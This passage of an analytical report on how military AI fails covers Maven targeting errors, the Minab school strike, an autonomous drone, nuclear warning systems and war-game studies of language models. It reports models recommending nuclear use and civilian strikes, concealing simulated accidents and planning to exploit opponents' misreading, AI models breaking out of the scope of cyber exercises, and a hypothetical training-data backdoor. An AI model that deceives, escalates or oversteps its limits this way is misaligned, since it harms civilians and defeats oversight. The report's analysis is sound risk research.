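US forces have long collected far more images than people can examine. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365), so software screens the images first. In Maven, a model draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite footage, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The system also takes in radar signals and electronic communications (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

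Without such a system, most of the pictures would go unseen, but wrong labels are a greater danger. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, repeated by Air Force Times, Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has improved since then, but the figures show why the analyst's check matters.

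When the school in Minab was struck on 28 February 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had wrongly listed it as a military target for about ten years. The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, it was fenced off from the base and gained playgrounds and bright paint. The military missed an analyst's 2019 note, which was in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The strike killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties. Other counts range from 156 to more than 170.

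One person had therefore noticed the change, but the information never reached the commanders, so the error belongs under "wrong and unnoticed". They did have a more general warning. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform repeatedly prompted users to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored the prompts for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The failure had gone unseen for ten years, but the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school site, according to an official cited in an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

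How far AI contributed is disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that people had made the mistake. A later Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's inquiry, summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), lists heavy reliance on AI alongside old intelligence, a wrong classification and hurried timelines. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Both accounts lead to the same entry on the consequence axis, because in each the force failed to tell a school from a naval facility, nobody in a position to stop the strike noticed, and the harm is permanent.

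Nobody can calculate an error rate from Minab. The White House claimed that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Some errors may never come to light, because a missile that hits an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms depot leaves little sign of the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without those checks, a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

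### Decision support

Once an analyst confirms a target, Maven proposes aircraft or missiles that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time. Its language model can list radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance. After a strike, the model can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to Klare.

It is unclear from public sources which model did this work in Iran. Most accounts name Claude, but the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn statement that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*). He made the statement as part of an effort to block a lawsuit against xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

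Bad advice does no harm until someone follows it, so an officer with enough time can correct this failure by rejecting the advice, but the software tends to remove that time. Kane and Chaudhry, citing Manson's book, give a pace of 5,000 targets in a day, or one every 17 seconds across the whole organisation. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control at such speeds, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

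*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark for measuring how often language models recommend unlawful targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played the countries involved in 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world, choosing actions from a catalogue over many turns. Drinkall measured how often they attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Another measure, the simulated non-combatant casualty value, quantified the civilian harm that a model would accept.

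All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The mean casualty value rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a tester who looked only at a model's first recommendations would have thought it more cautious than it was.

Newer models have replaced all three, and no officer reviewed their decisions before the simulated strikes. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use behave, and the percentages should not be applied to Maven. The gap between the models is more instructive, because switching from one to another changed the number of civilian strikes almost fourfold, and an officer reading recommendations on the same screen might not notice the switch.

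The Pentagon has since made such changes easier. In May 2026, after its dispute with Anthropic, it went from one approved supplier of leading models on its most secret networks to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That makes an outage less likely, since another model can take over. But testers now have eight suppliers' models to examine, and Kane and Chaudhry say the department has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

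It can take months to discover that advice was bad. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Former officials also said that the software had largely worked as programmed. If so, the capability failed because commanders used the software to find more targets when they needed a way to end the war, and a higher accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

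### Weapons

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that no person was steering it (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, first published in the *New York Times*). Its operators had programmed it to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

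According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), investigators found no antennas on the drones, and the group of about six that attacked that day sent no radio signals. Each drone carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the types of target in its code.

This is fairly strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone. The missing antenna is weaker evidence of how it chose a target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need one either. The claim that it chose its own target rests mainly on Ukrainian officials' description of the code. Ukraine is a party to the war, and the wreckage in the newspaper's photographs came from two other drones. Nvidia did confirm from the photographs that the modules were its own. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS,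 said the attack would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians.

The case is harder to classify than the headlines make it seem. The drone mistakenly hit a wall instead of the tanks. Everyone could see the error within a second, but nobody could undo it. There is little sign, however, that the drone acted beyond its limits. People chose the petrol station as the target, and local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these trial drones at pumps, tanks and recruitment offices. If the drone had hit the propane, it might have killed more people, but its operators would not have considered that a failure. The consequence axis records only failures, so it leaves out harm from a weapon that does what its users want.

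Removing the antenna exchanges one kind of failure for another. With no radio link for an enemy to jam or trace to a pilot, the drone is more likely to be available when its users want it. But if a family walks up to the tanks, no pilot can see them on a screen and turn the drone away. Some experts told Kramer that weapons with AI are safer than shells and unguided bombs because they can look before they strike. That may be true compared with a shell, but an autonomous drone lacks the check that a pilot provides.

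Such weapons are still rare. Meduza reports that until now both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target an operator has already chosen. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, though its rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

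### Cyber operations

In cyber defence, AI monitors network traffic for unusual behaviour and detects intruders, both of which Grand-Clément lists as current uses. The most serious error is missing an intruder, who may then stay for months and read everything. False alarms make that error more likely. Suppose a network records a million events a day, one of which is an intrusion, and the software catches 99 per cent of intrusions but also flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day for one real one. After a few weeks of dismissing false alarms, an analyst may dismiss the real one just as quickly.

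In cyber attacks, the greater danger is software that goes beyond the limits set for it. Armed forces publish almost nothing about their use of AI in such attacks, but AI is capable of carrying them out, since Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during exercises that should have confined them to fictional ones. A cyber weapon can also spread by itself. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017, did not use AI, yet it spread to companies around the world within hours and caused damage that the White House estimated at about 10 billion dollars.

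Much of the harm from cyber operations is reversible, which sets them apart from weapons. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days after the NotPetya attack. But backups cannot make stolen information secret again. If an intruder copies the list of a force's agents or the range of its radar, the force can only move the agents and change the radar.

### Logistics and maintenance

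Maven is now expanding into logistics. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the system was taking on supply chains, force readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The war with Iran had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock. Grand-Clément's map also includes choosing routes and transport, and monitoring equipment in use.

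Most logistics errors develop slowly and can be corrected. A lorry that takes fuel to the wrong base can drive on to the right one. Errors in a count are more dangerous because a wrong count looks the same as a correct one. Suppose the software lists 1,000 interceptor missiles, the depots hold 900, and the force fires 20 a day. The plan assumes that the missiles will last 50 days, but they run out after 45. Unless someone checks the depots, the error stays hidden until the last week, when it is too late for any factory to make the missing 100. A physical count on the first day would have revealed the error in an afternoon.

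Maintenance failures also vary in severity. Software that predicts when parts will wear out may order a replacement too early, which wastes money, or miss a crack in a turbine blade. A mechanic may find the crack at the next inspection, perhaps months later, or it may bring down the aircraft first. Logistics failures can therefore be dangerous, though the force usually has more time to find them.

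An outage is more disruptive when many users share one platform. During the war, use of Maven rose by 89 per cent on classified networks and 38 per cent on unclassified ones from one month to the next, according to Breaking Defense. Stanley says Maven has replaced between six and ten older systems for analysing data. If planners, suppliers and targeting officers all depend on it, and the older systems are gone, they have fewer ways to keep working when it fails.

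### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. The Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters divides the work into five functions. AI could assist with all of them, but the same mistake would have very different results in each.

| Function | Possible use of AI | Failure that matters most | Time to correct it |
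|---|---|---|---|
| Force management: maintaining, staffing and deploying the forces | Predicting when missile parts will wear out | A worn part that nobody notices | Weeks or months |
| Planning: preparing options in advance | Comparing options and estimating their effects | A false assumption that nobody notices | Months, unless a war comes first |
| Situation monitoring: detecting and assessing an attack | Combining data from satellites and radars | A false alarm that officers believe, or an attack they miss | Minutes |
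| Decision making: informing the leader, who decides | Summarising reports and options | A summary that leaves out a reason for doubt | Minutes |
| Force direction: sending and authenticating orders | Routing messages round damaged networks | A real order that does not arrive, or a false one that does | Minutes or less |

If a model misjudges the wear on a missile's valve, engineers have until the next inspection to find the error. Even if they never find it, the state has one unreliable missile among hundreds. If a model misreads a satellite image as a launch, there is much less time to catch the mistake, since a missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour and one from a submarine can take half that. A single rule for "AI in nuclear command" would be too strict for models that predict wear or too lax for models that detect launches.

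Two American incidents that did not involve AI show the difference between an outage and a false warning. In October 2010, faulty equipment cut the Air Force's normal communication with 50 missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. It had other ways to reach them, and the outage had no further consequences. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made warning displays show missiles that did not exist, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers recognised the error because the number of missiles displayed kept changing without any pattern and satellites and radars detected no missiles. An AI system that interprets sensor data might produce a steady, detailed false picture, which would be much harder to doubt.

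The comparison with raw sensor data is a safeguard that AI could also weaken. The United States looks for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars. If each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and the errors are independent, both will give one on the same day once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. Now suppose one model interprets the data from both, and a tenth of the false alarms are model errors that appear in both channels. False confirmation then happens once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and the officer would still see two sources in agreement.

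Governments reveal little about where they use AI in these functions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers only one row of the table. A president may control that decision and still depend on software to describe the attack, list the options and estimate how many minutes are left.

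Force direction is the main exception to the rule that an unnoticed error is worse than an outage. Nuclear forces must obey every valid order and never act without one. Engineers can add checks to make a false order less likely, but each check may also block a real one. Even the possibility of an outage can do harm, because leaders who doubt that their orders would get through after an attack may give local commanders advance authority to fire.

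## How a failed capability leads to escalation and wider harm

The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing everyone aboard. Nobody was hurt in 1983 when the Soviet warning system reported sunlight as missiles. The same capability failed in both cases, that of identifying what was in the sky, but the harm differed because the people who received the wrong information responded differently.

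The United States called the destruction of the airliner a mistake, but Iran's government called it deliberate. A government that believes an attack was deliberate has more reason to retaliate than one that accepts it was an accident, even if the death toll is the same. The consequence axis therefore records the harm as well as the lost capability.

### Three dimensions of harm

In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists describes harm along three dimensions. Magnitude ranges from a local disruption to mass death or a large war. Duration covers how soon the effects appear and how long they last. Depth is how far the damage reaches into political, economic and social life, and how hard it is to repair.

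| Dimension | Strike on an empty warehouse | False warning that officers dismiss | False warning that leaders act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | One building, no deaths | No physical damage | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Duration | Months, until the owner rebuilds | Minutes | Decades |
| Depth | Slight, unless such errors become common | Slight, though officers may trust the system less | Governments and economies could collapse |

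The small targeting error has a fairly predictable place on each dimension, but the false warning could fall almost anywhere because the same technical failure can end in a logbook entry or a nuclear war. Small errors also add up, as the Federation sees in the 2026 war with Iran. It warns that repeated minor errors can erode operators' trust in their systems.

The dimensions have no units, and the Federation gives no rule for weighing them against each other. For example, the theft of a list of a force's agents may cause no deaths this year but do damage for twenty years. An official who wants to rank that theft against a mistaken strike has to decide how much duration matters compared with magnitude.

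### Four routes from a failure to a crisis

The Federation identifies four ways military AI can make a crisis less stable. A hypothetical dispute between two nuclear-armed neighbours, North and South, shows how these four ways connect.

Misinterpretation begins when people mistake a malfunction for an enemy's decision. In a hypothetical case, North uses a model to track South's mobile missile launchers. After heavy snow, the model fails to detect half of them and reports that they have left their bases, although none has moved. North's analysts cannot see why the model's estimate changed, and they would expect launchers to leave their bases before an attack. North puts its bombers on alert. South's generals know of no innocent reason for the alert, so they send the launchers out to hide. The model now correctly reports that the launchers have gone, and North's analysts take this as proof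 that the first report was right.

Analysts may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning because it conflicts with their expectations or with the software's output.

Having less time to decide makes a misreading harder to catch. North's software can propose strikes on likely hiding places in seconds, so the generals ask for a decision within minutes. An analyst needs an hour to compare the report with older pictures. The president's advisers fear that South has equally fast software and that any delay will look like weakness or let South strike first, so they consult fewer people and skip checks. The Federation considers this the most important of the four routes. It requires only that each side expects the other to act quickly, even if neither side's software is aggressive.

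The crisis can then spread from one domain to another. North launches what it regards as a limited cyberattack on a radar that guides South's air defences. South also uses that radar to warn of nuclear attack, so its leaders conclude that North is preparing one. A state may also answer a cyberattack on its networks with missiles, and false stories online can change how leaders interpret a real event.

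Physical effects limit what either side can undo. North bombs three suspected hiding places and kills the soldiers there. An hour later, the analyst discovers the problem with the snow. North can correct its model, but its leaders may be unwilling to admit they attacked by mistake, and South has already concluded that North wants war. Even troop movements and public accusations, which don't kill anyone, may be hard for leaders to withdraw without losing face.

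The combination is more dangerous than the separate routes suggest, because each can make the others more likely. Suppose each of the four steps in the dispute has a one-in-ten chance of following the step before. If those chances stay fixed, the whole sequence follows one malfunction in 10,000 (0.1⁴). If the first misreading raises the chance of each later step to one in two, the figure is

0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125,

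or one malfunction in 80. These numbers are invented, and the Federation offers none of its own. Its argument rests on Cold War history and theories of escalation, and it says that instability is not inevitable.

The Federation also describes a danger that requires no malfunction. A government that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead in AI might relax its own safety rules or disrupt the rival's computing infrastructure.

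### What stopped the chain in 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite network Oko falsely reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations with the United States were already at their worst in years, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews many years later. He thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that Oko was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he was not certain he was right.

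Petrov therefore stopped the chain at misinterpretation. He had formed his idea of what an attack would look like independently of the satellites, and he could check their warning against separate data from the radars. He also reached his judgement before the alarm had led to any visible military response, so the Americans had nothing to misread in turn.

The Federation of American Scientists credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear catastrophe. That may be too strong, because his job was to report, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But he believed some of his colleagues would have passed the alarm on as genuine, which would have left Soviet leaders with a confirmed warning and very little time.

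AI could make such a false alarm less likely or harder to dismiss. A model trained on enough pictures of sunlit clouds might have recognised the reflection and raised no alarm. But a different model might have falsely reported 200 missiles instead of five, which would have removed Petrov's main reason for doubt.

### Language models in simulated crises

No historical false alarm shows how a language model would behave in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have had models play through invented crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which still allows models to act as advisers.

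*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early experiment, tested five models that are now obsolete. In each game, one model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack.

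All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 turns. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. For the other four models, the share never exceeded 0.21 per cent.

The scoring makes some of the results hard to interpret. An act of posturing earned 4 points and a nuclear attack 60, so 15 acts of posturing counted the same as one nuclear attack. From the calm start, GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear attacks as GPT-3.5 but had a slightly lower average score (19.1 against 20.9), so a commander who chose the model with the lower score would have chosen the one that launched more nuclear attacks.

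Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the calm scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, reduced its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result also suggests a risk, since an instruction of under 50 words could presumably make a model escalate more. A lower score does not mean better advice, because the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims.

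*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament between three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

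Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a rule that simulated accidents turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options for concessions, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

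GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A force that had tested it only without deadlines would have been badly misled about how it behaves under them. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

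The accident rule is most directly relevant to the misreading of malfunctions. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would raise it by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move learned that this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. That frequency is not evidence about real arsenals, because it follows from the game's rules. At 15 per cent per move, a game with 13 nuclear-level moves would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.85¹³).

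The prompts invited the models to consider disclosing accidents, but no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Some models planned to exploit this misreading, reasoning that an opponent who thought them reckless would be easier to intimidate.

Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. The game is a poor test of the taboo because its rules penalize restraint. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. In one scenario, players were also told that failing to strike first would mean "certain destruction".

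**GPT-5.2 in three experiments.** Two other studies also tested GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for a single move in a board game. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation.

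| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns at most | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a launch would win | 93–100% of runs |

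Part of the contrast comes from counting games in one experiment and answers in another. Payne's tournament had 658 moves (329 × 2). Before the final turns, 28 moves reached or exceeded the level of tactical nuclear use, and the final turns could add at most 42 more (21 × 2). The rate per move was therefore between 4 and 11 per cent, which sounds much less alarming than 95 per cent of games. Much of the rest probably comes from what each task rewarded.

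Small changes to a question can also change a model's advice. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a launch in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In another test with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent.

A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see that the answers varied.

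Such experiments can reveal weaknesses that a military should test for before it uses a model, such as sensitivity to deadlines or silence about accidents. They cannot be used to estimate the probability of a war, because in real command a model's advice would go through officers and ministers who may distrust it and who know that the deaths would be real. A military would also give the model its own instructions and data, which could change its answers.

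No human players faced the same choices as the models in Payne's games or Jensen's scenarios, so neither shows that models are more warlike than people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just state a team's decision.

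### The case that AI makes war less likely

AI might also reduce the danger by giving leaders better warning and more time to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists, who thought the effect depends on which nuclear function uses AI. AI could improve the analysis of surveillance data, find weaknesses in networks before an attacker does, and help verify arms agreements. It could also make the channels rival leaders use to talk in a crisis more resilient.

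Faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide only if they do not use the time saved to act sooner. If a missile will arrive in 30 minutes, and officers need 8 minutes to assess the warning and 7 to send orders, the president has 15 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the assessment to 2 minutes leaves 21 minutes for the decision. But if the military responds by asking for orders 6 minutes earlier, the president still has 15. One participant in the discussion argued that slow human channels can calm a crisis because they give diplomats time to talk.

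Better surveillance can also make a crisis worse, even when the software works perfectly. If North's software could reliably find all of South's hidden launchers, North would raise fewer false alarms. But South would fear losing its ability to retaliate, and might feel pressure to fire its missiles before North destroyed them.

The evidence for the stabilising case is thin. The discussion reports expert opinion, and Elbaum and Panter showed only that users can make one small model more cautious in a game. The war with Iran offers some evidence against it. US forces used Maven's speed mainly to strike more targets, and officials reportedly ignored its prompts to recheck old intelligence. But that was a conventional campaign by a much stronger side, and leaders who feared nuclear retaliation might use the time saved differently.

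Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of officers the software and another the separate sensor readings, and showing both groups the same mix of real and false alarms. They could then count the false alarms each group passed on and the real attacks it missed, and measure how much time it left for the decision.

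## Crossing the two lists: a worked example

This example crosses four causes of failure with four military capabilities to make a grid of sixteen squares. The causes are distribution shift, poisoned training data, automation bias and the loss of a supplier. The capabilities are target identification, decision support, logistics and missile warning. The grid is an illustration original to this report, and its entries are invented, though some resemble real events.

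| Cause | Target identification | Decision support | Logistics | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | In snow, a classifier labels a farmer's lorry as a troop carrier | A planning aid trained on tank battles recommends guarding the roads, and guerrillas come over the hills | A model trained on peacetime flying packs too few of a part that wears out in combat | A model trained on known missiles misses a new one with a cooler exhaust |
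| Poisoned data | A backdoor makes the classifier label any vehicle with a certain painted mark as civilian | Planted documents teach a language model that one river crossing is undefended | False repair records teach the software that a fuel pump lasts twice as long as it does | Altered recordings teach a model to treat one launch pattern as a test |
| Automation bias | An officer approves the label on the lorry without looking at the picture | Staff adopt the top-ranked plan without checking that its bridge still stands | A clerk trusts the count on the screen, and the shelf is empty | A duty officer passes on a false alarm because the software rates it as near certain |
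| Loss of a supplier | Analysts search drone footage by eye and find a launcher after it has fired | Staff write the plan by hand and finish after the enemy has moved | Staff search stock records in a spreadsheet, and ammunition leaves a day late | The filter for harmless heat sources stops working, and officers have to sort every detection themselves |

Every failure in the first three rows is an error that nobody notices in time, while in the last row the output is late or missing. The cause therefore often indicates how a capability will fail, and the capability largely determines the harm. However, this pattern partly reflects the choice of examples. A supplier could also secretly replace a good model with a worse one, and the errors would then go unnoticed.

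### Along a row

Reading along a row can show where one repair would protect several capabilities. The last row is the clearest case because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic affected many kinds of work at once. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, describes staff who went back to Microsoft Excel to search large datasets. Programmers lost a tool they used to write code, and Palantir, which develops Maven, had to rebuild parts of its software. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

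The change went faster than that. By September, just over six months after the order, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying it was a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". He also said that Maven's users preferred the new models. But Michael was a party to the dispute, and a month later Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote that it was still unclear whether the replacements were adequate. Either way, a second model that the Pentagon had already approved and tested would have shortened the disruption in every square of the row.

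In the first row, the remedy depends on the capability. Winter pictures would help the classifier but not a spare-parts model. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) built such a model for the A-10C, an American attack aircraft, to improve the packages of parts that keep a unit flying for 30 days without resupply. The model predicted failures better than the Air Force's existing method and saved money, but because it had learned from peacetime records, they could not tell whether the packages would be adequate in war. Regular retraining would help, but it requires someone to extract the repair records by hand, through scripts and nested menus, and then clean them.

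So each square in the first row has a separate cause of the same kind. They all need the same procedure (record the conditions, compare them with the training data, retrain), but each needs its own data. A single repair covers several squares only if their systems share a component. For example, if the targeting tool and the logistics tool both run on one purchased model with a backdoor, replacing that model repairs both. Finding the backdoor is harder, partly because a buyer may know little about how the supplier trained the model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) raises this problem for software that classifies military vehicles.

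*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes the same trade-off for insurers that build on one large model. When the provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits. But an error in the shared model can enter all their calculations at once, and buying from several vendors does not reduce this risk if the vendors all use that model. An army that sends one repair to four capabilities should therefore test it in all four before deploying it, since a faulty update could affect them all.

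### Down a column

Reading down a column can reveal a fallback that protects one capability whatever the cause of failure. American missile warning, for example, cross-checks infrared satellites against ground radars. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this cross-check a "fundamental and critical design feature" in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

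The radars would help in each square of the column. They could detect the missile with the cooler exhaust, although some minutes later than a satellite should have. They would also detect an attack that a poisoned satellite model misclassified as a test, unless the attacker had tampered with the radar software too. A duty officer who received a high-confidence false alarm could see that the radars showed nothing. Officers who had lost their software filter could use the radars to sort the satellite detections.

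People still have to use the fallback. The false warning of June 1980 reached Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, through NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that analysed warnings. A separate display, fed directly by the sensors, showed no missiles, but the duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines anyway. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Afterwards, however, the duty officer received new instructions to compare the two sources first under most conditions.

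A fallback usually protects only the capability in its own column. For example, the radars used to check a missile warning can't replace the physical stock count used to check the supply of fuel pumps. Training a duty officer to look at the second display might also help a targeting officer, but that training addresses a cause of failure, automation bias, and so applies along a row.

### What an alert means

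The same software can also deserve very different amounts of trust in two columns. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. An army uses it to find enemy vehicles in a battle zone, where 30 per cent of the objects it examines are real targets. A warning centre uses an equally accurate detector for missile attacks, and one warning event in 10,000 is a real attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alert is right is

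(share of real cases × 0.99) ÷ (share of real cases × 0.99 + share of other cases × 0.01).

For 10,000 cases of each kind, that gives:

| | Target identification | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 3,000 | 1 |
| Real cases that the detector flags | 2,970 | About 1 |
| Other cases that it wrongly flags | 70 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 98% | About 1% |

The flaw is the same in both places, but an alert is almost certainly right in the battle zone and almost certainly wrong in the warning centre. An officer who learned to trust the software in the first job could be dangerously overconfident in the second. The same problem can arise within one column when the army moves its detector to another place. In a city where only one vehicle in 100 is a target, half the alerts will be wrong.

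Software would have to improve a great deal to help the warning centre. For half of the centre's alerts to be right, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent without missing more real attacks. Hart and Goldwater described balancing false flags against missed attacks as a continuing problem, because a detector sensitive enough to catch every launch also reacts to other sources of heat.

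The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but their report gives some idea of the real numbers. From January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents went to a second level, which brought in more senior officers, and none reached the third, which would have included the president. None of the 3,850 conferences involved a real attack, so by the rule of thumb engineers use for failure-free trials, the share of real attacks is below about one in 1,300. The true share could be far lower, and it would probably rise in a crisis.

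If a second sensor, a radar, is as accurate as the satellite detector and its errors are independent, an alert from both is right about 50 per cent of the time. A third independent source would raise that to about 99 per cent. But if the false alarms come from a component that all three share, an alert from all three is still right only 1 per cent of the time.

### Ten functions and one shared component

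Shared components matter across capabilities as well as within them. Suppose an army uses AI in ten functions, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more happen on the same day is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.43 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten functions depend on one component, which fails on 1 per cent of days and is the only possible cause of failure. Each function still fails on 1 per cent of days, but all ten fail together. A middle case is probably more realistic. In the table below, a tenth of each function's failures come from the shared component, and the rest are independent.

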